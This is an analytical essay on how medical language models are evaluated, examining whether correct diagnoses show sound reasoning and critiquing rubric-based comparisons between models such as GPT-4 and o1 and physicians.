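# Diagnostic accuracy as evidence of sound reasoning in medical language models

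## What a correct diagnosis can and cannot show

A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. Given a description of a patient, it can name a likely disease and write out reasons for the choice. On many tests, its answers are now as good as physicians' or better. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten commercial models from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the diagnoses that doctors had recorded for 300 inpatients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. All ten models had higher average scores than the doctors' diagnoses.

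A hospital considering such a model needs to know whether it reasons soundly, as well as how often it was right about past patients. The next patient may differ from all of them, and a physician may have to decide whether to trust the model's reasons. Here, reasoning is sound if the evidence available at the time supports the conclusion and the reasoner weighs the serious alternatives.

### Diagnosis as a process

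Physicians use "diagnosis" to mean both the name of a disease and the work of identifying it. *Diagnostic reasoning in internal medicine* (Corazza, Lenti and Howdle, 2020) illustrates the work with a young woman who has chronic diarrhoea. The physician asks when the diarrhoea began and how it changed, and examines her. She has iron-deficiency anaemia, a history of late first menstruation and no abdominal pain. The physician condenses these findings into a short summary in medical terms, called the problem representation, and uses it to draw up a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, usually ranked by likelihood or danger.

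The possible diagnoses for this patient include irritable bowel syndrome, which is common in young women, Crohn's disease, and coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten that damages the small intestine. The absence of pain counts against irritable bowel syndrome and Crohn's disease, while the anaemia and late menstruation suggest that she absorbs nutrients poorly, as people with coeliac disease do. The physician next chooses tests that could settle the diagnosis, here coeliac antibodies or an intestinal biopsy, and revises the ranking when the results arrive. A physician who treated the diarrhoea and anaemia without ordering either test would commit premature closure, which means settling on one diagnosis before adequately considering the alternatives. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes diagnosis as iterative,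 with each round of information narrowing the possibilities.

Studies of language models usually test only part of this. Their typical test item is a vignette, a written patient case that supplies the findings. In the examination questions used in *Assessing the validity of test scores using response process data*, for instance, a brief scenario replaces the interview, the physical examination and the medical records, so the test-taker never has to decide what to ask.

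The simplest way to score a vignette is to compare the model's diagnosis with a reference answer. For a ranked list, researchers often report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k. Free text needs a rubric, a list of criteria with points. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) used an 18-point rubric, with three points for the final diagnosis and 15 for five reasoning criteria. Two physicians independently applied it to answers on 180 vignettes. They checked, among other things, whether the model had turned plain descriptions into medical terms, such as "purpura" for a purplish skin lesion that does not blanch under pressure. Some rubrics contain presence-based criteria, which give points for mentioning something regardless of what else the answer says. A response can therefore earn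 points for naming an important alternative diagnosis even if it then dismisses that diagnosis for a bad reason.

Many models also produce a reasoning trace, step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. *MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reprints a trace from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, about a patient with Wilson disease, an inherited disorder of copper metabolism, who had received a liver transplant and later developed psychosis. The trace mentions that the brain scan showed no copper deposits, dismisses Wilson disease as the cause and attributes the psychosis to the transplant. The physicians who published the case had also ruled out the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, substance use and other medical causes, and diagnosed schizophrenia.

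### Four things a study can measure

A study may measure whether a model's answer is correct, whether its stated reasoning is good, whether its explanation reflects how it reached the answer, or whether it still performs well when the case changes. Success on one of these measures does not establish success on the others.

Patient safety specialists distinguished between a diagnosis and the reasoning behind it before language models existed. The National Academies describe a framework by David Newman-Toker that separates failures of the diagnostic process from failures of the diagnostic label. In this framework, a faulty process that ends in the right label is a near miss, while a wrong label after a faultless process is an unavoidable misdiagnosis.

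*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a near miss by GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. The question involved pupils that narrow when the patient looks at something close but not in response to light. GPT-4V chose the correct diagnosis but gave no sound reason for excluding Argyll Robertson pupil, which produces the same sign and is classically caused by syphilis. In a patient who did have syphilis, that reasoning would not have prevented a mistake. The National Academies give an example of the reverse, in which a patient dies of a heart attack without chest pain or any other symptom that a physician could have missed. The physician's diagnosis was wrong, but no error in the reasoning can be identified.

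*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) assesses expressed reasoning, which is the reasoning visible in a model's text, whatever process produced the answer. According to the paper, a score is a judgement about one response under stated conditions and gives no direct evidence of the model's internal process, its general competence or any benefit to patients. Raters must judge a response only on the evidence available at the decision point, so in the case of the silent heart attack the physician would lose points for the answer but none for the reasoning. The rubric is still a proposal, and nobody has yet tested whether different raters reach similar scores with it.

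Correct answers and good expressed reasoning often go together. Bassett and colleagues had three language models score both from 1 to 5 for 3,033 pairings of a case with a model. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. This does not rule out superficial pattern matching, although Bassett and colleagues conclude that it does. The scoring models had the expert panel's diagnosis and reasoning when they gave both scores, and an argument for the wrong disease can hardly resemble the panel's argument for the right one. A model that recognised a familiar pattern and then composed a textbook justification would produce the same correlation.

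Jin and colleagues tested GPT-4V on 207 image questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It answered 81.6% correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians without reference works. Physicians who read its explanations found a flaw in 35.5% of the cases it had answered correctly. Most of the flaws were in its descriptions of the images, and fewer were in its step-by-step reasoning (12.4%). Only one physician judged each question, and the model dates from 2023, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They do show that a model can answer correctly and still give a flawed explanation.

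Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation reflects what produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people can judge only plausibility, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

An explanation that helps its users may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the system decides. A physician's high rating of a model's reasoning is therefore evidence of plausibility, and perhaps of medical quality, but not of faithfulness.

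Jacovi and Goldberg also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies. Researchers have not settled how to measure that degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a field that relies on indirect tests whose results can vary across tasks and models. One common test, ablation, removes a piece of evidence or reasoning to see whether the answer changes. If a model's explanation presents the anaemia as decisive, but the model still diagnoses coeliac disease after the anaemia is removed from the case, the explanation is suspect, though the remaining findings may have been enough by themselves.

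Researchers can test whether a model's performance holds when the case changes by observing its behaviour, without trusting any explanation it gives. They often use a counterfactual pair, which is two similar cases whose differing details make different diagnoses correct. *MamaReason* (2026) reports results for 217 pairs. Its model trained by reinforcement learning diagnosed 180 of the base cases correctly, but it got the changed version wrong for 42 of those. Its accuracy was 83% on the base cases and 64% when both versions had to be correct.

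One possible cause of such a gap is a shortcut, a pattern that yields correct answers on a test without the evidence that would justify them. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) describes models that relied on familiar diagnostic patterns without checking the reference material retrieved for them. In other cases, the models disregarded the evidence and still answered correctly.

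### Three roles for a language model

In a study, a language model can answer the case, explain its own answer, or serve as a model grader, which scores another model's answer or its own. *MedCaseReasoning* uses models in all three roles. The model under test made a diagnosis and wrote a reasoning trace. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether the diagnosis matched the published one, and o4-mini checked which of the physicians' reasons appeared in the trace. A model that performs well in one role may perform poorly in another, and a lenient grader can raise a score even when the diagnoses are no better.

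*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that most research on physicians and language models has scored the correctness of the diagnoses and neglected how the explanations affect physicians' decisions. Researchers also lack full access to some models' reasoning. Wu and colleagues could not score the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the most accurate commercial model they tested, because OpenAI did not release its full traces.

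### What a correct answer is worth as evidence

Physicians use Bayes' rule to update the probability of a disease after a test, based on the probability beforehand and the test's accuracy. The same calculation applies to a model's diagnosis, with sound reasoning in place of the disease and a correct answer in place of the positive result.

Suppose that before seeing the answer an observer gives sound reasoning a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that sound reasoning reaches the correct diagnosis 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 70% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and come from no study. After a correct answer,

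P(sound given correct) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.70 × 0.5) = 0.475 / 0.825 ≈ 0.58.

The observer has learned very little. If unsound reasoning succeeded only 20% of the time, a correct answer would raise the probability that the reasoning was sound from 0.5 to about 0.83. The table keeps the prior at 0.5 and the success rate of sound reasoning at 0.95, and varies only how often unsound reasoning succeeds.

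| Success rate of unsound reasoning | Probability of soundness after a correct answer | Probability of soundness after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Passing a test is evidence of sound reasoning only to the extent that unsound reasoning would fail it. In the bottom row, unsound reasoning does as well as sound reasoning, so the answer is no evidence of which one produced it.

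Even a long run of correct answers may not show that a model reasons soundly. If sound reasoning succeeds 95% of the time and unsound reasoning 70%, ten correct answers in a row raise the probability of sound reasoning from 0.5 to about 0.95. But this calculation assumes that the ten successes are independent and that the 70% figure is known. A shortcut that works on one item may well work on similar items, especially if the same people wrote them all in the same way. And usually nobody knows how well unsound reasoning would do on a given test. A score of 95% is equally consistent with sound reasoning and with a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time.

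A model's accuracy can sometimes be compared with what a crude rule would score. In *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*, Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on patients from a data set of 160, of whom 85% had rheumatoid arthritis. A program that always answered "rheumatoid arthritis" would be right for 85% of that data set. The best model's reported accuracy was about 95%, and specialists judged some 68% of the reasoning incorrect. The mix of patients greatly affects what the accuracy can show, although Maharana and colleagues argue that it does not matter because they were evaluating reasoning.

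The specialists read explanations for only ten patients, five with the disease and five without. GPT-4o diagnosed nine or ten of them correctly, depending on the set-up, but the specialists rated its reasoning correct for only two to four. GPT-4o was doing more than repeating one diagnosis, which would have been correct for five patients. Ten patients are too few to estimate how often its reasoning fails.

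The right-hand column of the table suggests that wrong answers are more informative than correct ones, which is true only if sound reasoning is rarely marked wrong. Some scoring methods don't meet that condition. In *MedUPS* (2026), models predict what a published case report recorded next, so a sensible prediction can be marked wrong because the physicians did something else. When the researchers had a language model sort one system's failures, it classed predictions as clinically wrong in only 2.0% of all decisions. That figure is a lower bound, since the sorting model was told to give the benefit of the doubt and no clinician checked its work.

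Reference diagnoses can also be wrong. Bassett and colleagues asked their most senior physicians to settle the 20 cases in which the models and the expert panels disagreed most. Measured against the senior physicians' diagnoses, most of the models did better than the panels. The senior physicians had seen the models' and the panels' answers, and cases chosen for disagreement do not represent the rest, but the result suggests that a mismatch with the reference diagnosis is not always a failure of reasoning.

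### The case for judging by answers

Some would say that this holds models to a standard that physicians never meet. An examiner cannot see a trainee's reasoning either and must infer it from what the trainee says and does. According to Corazza and colleagues, experienced physicians often recognise a disease by unconscious intuition, so they may be unable to report how they did it. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) observe in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the instruments for assessing human reasoning generally assume that a person's words are a meaningful account of it. They consider this assumption questionable for people and more so for models.

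Patients benefit from a correct diagnosis regardless of how anyone reached it. The National Academies define diagnostic error by its outcome, as a failure to establish an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. They chose this definition because the explanation matters most to patients.

The comparison with physicians is fair, but a vignette that a shortcut can solve is weak evidence about a physician's reasoning too. The argument from patients' benefit is strongest when the test cases resemble future patients. If a model has correctly diagnosed 95% of a representative sample of a clinic's patients, and the mix of patients stays the same, the next patient has good reason to trust its diagnosis even if nobody can vouch for its reasoning. That reason is weaker when the model is used at another hospital or the patient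 has a rare disease that looks like a common one. It is also of limited help to a physician who disagrees with the model about a particular patient and has to decide which is right.

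## Comparisons with physicians on scored cases

Several studies have given language models and physicians the same cases and asked other physicians to score the answers. Many of the scores cover the written reasoning as well as the diagnosis, so they seem to measure more than accuracy. What the scores can show depends on what earns points. Two well-known comparisons used a scale first developed to assess the notes that doctors in training write about their patients.

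### R-IDEA, a scale for written notes

A doctor who admits a patient to hospital writes a note with the findings, the likely diagnosis and the plan. Medical educators in the United States designed the IDEA tool (interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning and alternatives) to assess students' clinical skills from these notes. In a 2011 study, 22 trained raters who used the tool agreed only moderately. Their intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.53 for reporting the case, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making.

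Physicians at an academic medical centre in New York later revised the tool by describing what a note must contain to earn each score. Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA) has a maximum of ten points, four of them for the interpretive summary, which is much the same as the problem representation. The differential diagnosis, the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the explanation of the alternatives are worth up to two points each. When three physicians scored the same 50 notes, their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.84.

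The New York team also scored 252 notes by residents (doctors in specialist training) and more senior trainees. The notes averaged 5.75 in total but only 0.49 out of two for explaining the alternatives, probably because the trainees spent little time on it. A writer who always explains why each alternative is less likely will therefore score well above a typical trainee.

The team, which did not have the patients' full records, scored whether a note demonstrated reasoning but not whether the reasoning was accurate, though it expected that supervisors using the scale would judge both. A note with a mistaken argument can therefore earn a high R-IDEA score.

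### GPT-4 and 39 physicians

In 2024 Stephanie Cabral, Adam Rodman and colleagues in Boston used R-IDEA to compare GPT-4 with physicians. Mitchell (2024) describes the study's design in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*, written for their hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The study included 18 residents and 21 attending physicians, who have finished their training. Each worked through one of 20 simulated cases in four stages: the first complaint and vital signs, further questions to the patient, the physical examination, and test results. At every stage they wrote a differential diagnosis and justified it. GPT-4 received the same instructions and completed all 20 cases.

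GPT-4 had a median score of 10, the attendings 9 and the residents 8. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reports that 13.8% of GPT-4's responses contained incorrect reasoning, compared with 12.5% of the attendings' and 2.8% of the residents'. Those percentages correspond to 11 of GPT-4's 80 responses, 10 of the attendings' 80 and 2 of the residents' 72.

GPT-4 and the attendings made about as many errors as each other, while the residents made the fewest, significantly fewer than GPT-4. Yet the residents also had the lowest R-IDEA scores. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its error rate is out of date, but the result still shows that R-IDEA can rank writers quite differently from a count of their mistakes.

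### Six experiments with OpenAI's o1

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 models with physicians in six experiments. Rodman was again one of the senior researchers. The o1 models, first released in September 2024, work through intermediate steps before they answer. Five experiments tested an early version, o1-preview, on written cases. For these, the researchers collected new answers only from the model and took the physicians' results from earlier publications. In the sixth, physicians and models did the same task using records of real emergency patients.

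**Published case conferences.** The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult cases in which an expert works towards a diagnosis that the article then reveals. O1-preview produced a differential diagnosis for 143 of them. Two physicians rated each list on the Bond score, from 0 (nothing on the list is close to the true diagnosis) to 5 (the list contains the exact diagnosis). The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and ranked first in 52%. On 70 cases that GPT-4 had also attempted, 88.6% of o1-preview's lists scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained an exact or very close diagnosis, compared with 72.9% of GPT-4's. On 101 cases that physicians had attempted in an earlier study, o1-preview had higher top-1 and top-10 accuracy than the physicians.

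The Bond score does not depend on where the correct diagnosis appears in the list. In one case from *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same study, the patient was infected with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals. O1-preview ranked anthrax of the skin as the most likely diagnosis, tularaemia second and *Erysipelothrix* third. The list received the full five points, and the preprint presents it as a correct diagnosis.

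The model could have seen some of these cases in training. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages imply that the later group had only about 34 cases, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memory.

O1-preview also proposed the next tests for 136 of the cases. Raters judged 87.5% of its plans nearly identical to what the patient's doctors had done, 11% helpful and 1.5% unhelpful.

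O1-preview answered the 20 cases that Cabral and colleagues had used to test GPT-4. It earned a perfect R-IDEA score on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attendings and 16 of 72 for residents. When nearly every response gets full marks, the scale can't separate good responses from better ones. Brodeur and colleagues did not repeat the count of incorrect reasoning, but they did measure the share of "cannot-miss" diagnoses (dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider even when they are unlikely) that the model listed at the first stage. Its median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than that of GPT-4, the attendings or the residents.

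The largest gap in the paper was on five management cases, known as Grey Matters. Models and physicians had to decide what to do next for a patient, including tests and treatment. O1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for physicians who could use GPT-4, and 34% for physicians with conventional resources such as reference works and internet searches.

**Unpublished diagnostic cases.** Six cases came from a 1994 study of diagnostic computer programs and have been kept unpublished so that nobody can memorise them. Each answer consisted of three diagnoses, evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 97% for o1-preview and 74% for physicians using conventional resources. A statistical model estimated the difference at 20.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9).

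**Estimates of probability.** The researchers compared o1-preview with 553 practitioners who estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. Longer answers do not score higher on this task. The results were mixed. After a positive test for reduced blood flow to the heart, an expert panel's reference range was 2% to 11%. O1-preview's median estimate was 10.9%, while the practitioners' was 70%. After a positive test for a urinary tract infection, the reference range was 0% to 8.3%, but o1-preview's median estimate was 90% and the practitioners' was 80%.

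**Emergency patients.** The last experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess. The full o1 model, OpenAI's GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine each gave up to five diagnoses at each of three points: after a nurse assessed the patient's urgency on arrival (triage), after an emergency physician saw the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Two other attendings scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

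The table gives the percentage of patients for whom a list had a Bond score of 4 or 5. The number of patients missed can be calculated from these percentages.

| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (25 missed) | 55.3% (34 missed) | 50.0% (38 missed) |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% (21 missed) | 61.8% (29 missed) | 52.6% (36 missed) |
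| Admission | 81.6% (14 missed) | 78.9% (16 missed) | 69.7% (23 missed) |

The two scorers gave the same score only 54% of the time. Disagreement is common in such judgements. In *ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025), pairs of emergency physicians rated how new evidence should change the likelihood of a diagnosis and chose the same point on a five-point scale 52.6% of the time. Because the scorers did not know the source of each list, their disagreement would tend to obscure a difference between o1 and the physicians rather than create one.

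This is the best-controlled of the six experiments, but it scored only lists of diagnoses. The experiments that scored written reasoning relied on physicians' results from earlier studies.

### How the management cases award points

The Grey Matters cases come from a randomised trial that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. They gave 92 physicians an hour to answer up to five cases. The half who could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources averaged 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for the other physicians and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone.

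For each case, a panel of five experts drew up a rubric that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. Wrong answers carried no penalty, and each question had a maximum number of points. Goh and colleagues warn that a score of 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. A higher score means a more comprehensive answer, and no particular score is the threshold for good care.

Suppose the rubric for a question about unexplained weight loss gives one point for each of 19 suitable tests or enquiries. A physician who suspects an overactive thyroid or bowel cancer names seven tests, all on the rubric, and scores 7/19, or 37%. A model names 30 tests, 16 of them on the rubric, and scores 16/19, or 84%, with no deduction for the other 14.

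If the rubric deducted p points for each test it doesn't list, the model's total would be 16 − 14p, and the physician would score higher if p were more than 9/14, or about 0.64. With a deduction of one full point per test, the model would score 2/19, or 11%. The ranking of these two answers therefore depends entirely on the penalty, which the Grey Matters rubric sets at zero. Some benchmarks that score each stage of a case do penalise long lists. Unnecessary tests can lead to false alarms and further procedures for patients.

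Goh and colleagues checked in two ways whether their scoring had distorted the trial. They adjusted for the length of the answers, which reduced GPT-4's benefit to physicians from 6.5 to 3.7 percentage points. They also had one physician, who did not know which group had written each response, rate its potential for harm. The rates of severe potential harm were 7.7% with GPT-4 and 7.5% without. Both checks concern physicians who used GPT-4, so they do not show how harmful o1-preview's much higher-scoring answers might have been.

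### Li's critique

A month after the *Science* paper appeared, Allen Li argued in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that that paper's most quoted result, 89% against 34% on the management cases, measures something narrower than clinical reasoning. *Science* also posted the critique as an eLetter, a comment attached to the paper.

Li's main objection is that the scoring favours naming as many possibilities as one can. In the paper's sample management rubric, the question on involuntary weight loss has 22 items worth 19 points in total. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, as does asking whether the patient can afford food. The maximum per question hardly limits long answers here, because a response must name most of the items to reach it. Li acknowledges that another question, on antibiotics, gives no points for explicitly wrong treatments.

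Li also cites the case of a patient with Crohn's disease from the published conferences. O1-preview's plan in the preprint has 30 lines of tests and four specialist consultations. The raters scored it as helpful, the second-highest rating, on a scale that had no penalty for excess. Li counts a bone marrow biopsy among the excesses, but the model had proposed one only if other findings suggested leukaemia.

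Brodeur and colleagues conceded in the preprint that o1-preview tends to be wordy and that this might have raised its scores. The published paper's list of limitations omits the point.

It is harder to say how much of o1-preview's 89% comes from length. GPT-4 scored 42% on the same cases under the same rubric, so being a model does not guarantee a high score. O1-preview may have scored higher because it knew more, or only because it listed more. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, each additional 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points out of 100. At that rate, the 48-point gap between o1-preview and physicians with conventional resources would require some 16,000 extra characters per case, or roughly 2,500 words. But a list of tests fits more scoring items into 100 characters than ordinary prose does, so this estimate may understate the effect of length on the model's score.

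Li finds support in the other experiments, saying that the model's advantage is small or absent wherever the measure calls for focused judgement. The paper bears this out only in part:

- On cannot-miss diagnoses, Li is right that o1-preview had no significant advantage, although the comparison covered only 18 cases.
- On the unpublished diagnostic cases, the format limited everyone to three diagnoses and three next steps, and the estimated advantage over physicians was still about 20 points. With six cases the estimate is very uncertain, which is different from being small.
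- On probabilities, the preprint's table gives 12 estimates across four conditions. O1-preview's average error was smaller than the practitioners' on 11 of them, and often much smaller.
- On the published conferences, o1-preview beat physicians on top-1 accuracy, which gives no credit for a long list.

Li next objects that the physicians' results in five of the six experiments came from earlier publications, which the paper confirms. In a summary above the letter, Li adds that the physicians had answered different cases from the model. This is wrong for the management cases, the unpublished diagnostic cases and the cases from Cabral and colleagues, where the model answered the same cases that physicians had answered earlier.

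However, the physicians' answers and the model's answers had different graders. Three physicians graded the management trial without knowing which group had written each answer. Two others graded o1-preview's answers, and the preprint's methods mention no blinding at that step. If these two were more generous, they would have raised the model's score without changing the physicians' scores. The researchers could have tested for this by mixing some of the trial's answers, unlabelled, with the model's. Without such a test, nobody can tell whether the change of graders helped or hurt the model, or by how much.

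### Does the model's advantage disappear with more information?

Li regards the emergency experiment as the strongest part of the paper but interprets it differently. At triage, o1 led the two physicians by about 12 and 17 percentage points. At admission, its lead over Physician 1 was under three points and no longer significant. Li concludes that the model was narrowly better when information was sparse and equivalent to the physicians once full information was available.

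At triage, o1 included an exact or very close diagnosis in its list of up to five for 67.1% of patients. Li misdescribes this figure as the share of patients for whom o1 ranked the correct diagnosis first. The limit of five also weakens the suggestion that o1 led at triage because it listed many diagnoses, since the physicians could give five too, though they may not always have done so.

O1's lead over Physician 2 grew from 17 points at triage to about 20 after the emergency physician's assessment, then fell to about 12 at admission. Part of that fall may be a ceiling effect. As everyone's accuracy rises, fewer patients remain on whom one participant can outdo another, and some records may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. O1 missed the diagnosis in 34% fewer patients than Physician 2 at triage, 42% fewer after the assessment and 39% fewer at admission, so by this measure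 its advantage lasted. Its advantage over Physician 1 faded, from 26% fewer misses at triage and 28% fewer after the assessment to 13% fewer at admission.

A non-significant difference also does not establish that o1 and Physician 1 were equally accurate. At admission, o1 was right for 62 of the 76 patients and Physician 1 for 60. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −10 to +15 percentage points. That range includes no difference, a lead for the physician, and a lead for o1 as large as the one at triage. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to choose beforehand the largest difference that would not matter and then study enough patients to rule out a larger one.

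Li makes a stronger point about the practical importance of triage, where doctors rarely make a decision on the differential diagnosis alone. Brodeur and colleagues similarly call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency doctors are often more concerned with how urgently to treat patients and where to send them than with the exact diagnosis. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release's reference to emergency room decisions. The participants had given second opinions from records and had not managed any patients.

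The paper lists other limitations. The participants worked only from text, without seeing or hearing a patient. Clinicians had selected and tidied many of the written cases, which may make models look better than they would on ordinary records. Newer models had replaced o1-preview before the paper appeared. Peter Brodeur told the outlet DHI that the researchers were in no way advocating replacing physicians, and that the next step was to study prospectively how models and physicians work together.

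### Physicians' ratings of advice in Kenyan clinics

Some of these gaps are smaller in an audit of a system that clinicians were already using. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. They could press a button in the patient's electronic record to send their notes to GPT-4o and receive comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

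The panel rated the model's consideration of alternative diagnoses as strong in 83% of responses and partial in 15%. In one partial response, about a five-year-old with a month of runny nose and snoring, the model focused on sinusitis and did not consider enlarged adenoids. The panel found major gaps or misleading information in 1.6% of responses. In one of these, the model did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen.

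The panel's questions also covered harm, unlike the scales in the Boston studies. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 responses, or 7.8%, most often an inappropriate medicine or the omission of a critical diagnosis. They also judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 responses agreed entirely or mostly with local guidelines. Only 14 did not, so at least 101 of the harmful responses must have agreed at least mostly with the guidelines, and a rubric that counted only good advice would have missed the harm in them.

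The clinicians did not reliably filter out the bad advice. Their final notes included all or part of the harmful recommendation in 67 of the 115 cases, although follow-up found no patients injured by it. In 62% of all consultations, they changed nothing in response to the model.

These ratings are based on ordinary clinic notes, omissions included, so they are more relevant to practice than scores on tidied cases. They are weaker as a comparison with physicians because the reviewers knew they were judging a model and had no physician's advice based on the same notes to rate alongside it. The model also started from the clinician's own assessment, and a response could be rated strong for correctly endorsing the clinician's list. The ratings don't measure how often the model's preferred diagnosis proved correct, so a response could be rated strong for offering plausible alternatives even if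 the patient had something else.

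## Benchmarks that score each stage of a case

A single score for a whole case can hide poor performance at one stage. A model may consider too few possibilities at the start but still name the right disease once the test results are in. Some benchmarks therefore score each stage separately, and in two of them models did much worse on differential diagnoses than on final diagnoses. The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers score a list of possible diagnoses.

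### Twenty-one models on 29 vignettes

In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. These online cases take the reader through an illness in steps, with questions that can have several correct answers. The questions fell into five domains: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management, and a miscellaneous group. Each model worked through every vignette three times, with its earlier answers available as it went. The newest models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro, date from the second half of 2025.

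Nearly every model did best on final diagnosis and worst on differential diagnosis. Medical Economics reported that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had complete information. On differential diagnosis, their failure rate often exceeded 80%, counting any answer that was not fully correct as a failure. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open and refine them.

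Medical students matched each free-text response to the manual's answer options and gave full credit only if the response included every correct option and no incorrect one. A response that listed only four of the five correct diagnoses failed, as did one that listed all five plus a sixth that the manual counts as wrong.

An all-or-nothing rule makes questions with many options harder to pass, even for a model whose skill never varies. Suppose a model handles each option correctly with the same probability, and its mistakes are independent. The table shows how often it would fail a question under this rule, for illustrative numbers of options.

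| Chance of handling one option correctly | Failure rate with 1 option | With 5 options | With 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 56% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 23% | 40% |

If the model has a 0.85 chance of judging each option correctly, it fails 15% of the questions that depend on one option and 80% of those that depend on ten. A final diagnosis is usually one disease and a differential is a list, so the scoring rule alone could produce a difference about as large as the one in the study. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster in hard cases, which would somewhat lower the failure rates for questions with many options.

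The all-or-nothing rule probably does not explain the whole gap between final-diagnosis and differential questions. Rao and colleagues also report overall accuracy of between 81% and 90% for each model. These figures presumably include partial credit, although the article doesn't say so, because they can hardly come from the same all-or-nothing scoring as failure rates above 80%. In a statistical model of this accuracy, final-diagnosis questions scored 13 percentage points above testing questions and differential questions scored 8 points below them, so a gap of about 21 points remains on what seems to be the more lenient measure.

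Some of that gap may reflect the task. The differential comes early, when many conditions are still possible, and the final diagnosis comes after the test results. Physicians might show a gap too, but the study included no physicians for comparison.

The failure rates are also weak evidence of premature closure, because a model fails the question both when it stops too early, after naming one disease, and when it makes the opposite error of adding an unlikely disease to a complete list. Counting omissions and additions separately would distinguish these errors. Partial credit would also help. Nephrologists gave it in *Clinical Evaluation of the Clinical Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, which used nine kidney cases, by scoring each of nine reasoning steps 0 for incorrect, 1 for reasonable but suboptimal, or 2 for correct.

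Two features of the set-up affect how far the results apply to models in use. Rao and colleagues left reasoning settings off wherever they could, so some models probably performed below their best. The vignettes are also on the public web, so they may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised the scores.

### PrIME-LLM and the shape of a polygon

Rao and colleagues wanted a summary score that rewarded models for doing well in every domain. They plotted each model's five accuracies on a radar plot, which has one axis per domain, and joined the points to form a polygon. The PrIME-LLM score is the area of this polygon divided by the area for a model with 100% accuracy in all five domains.

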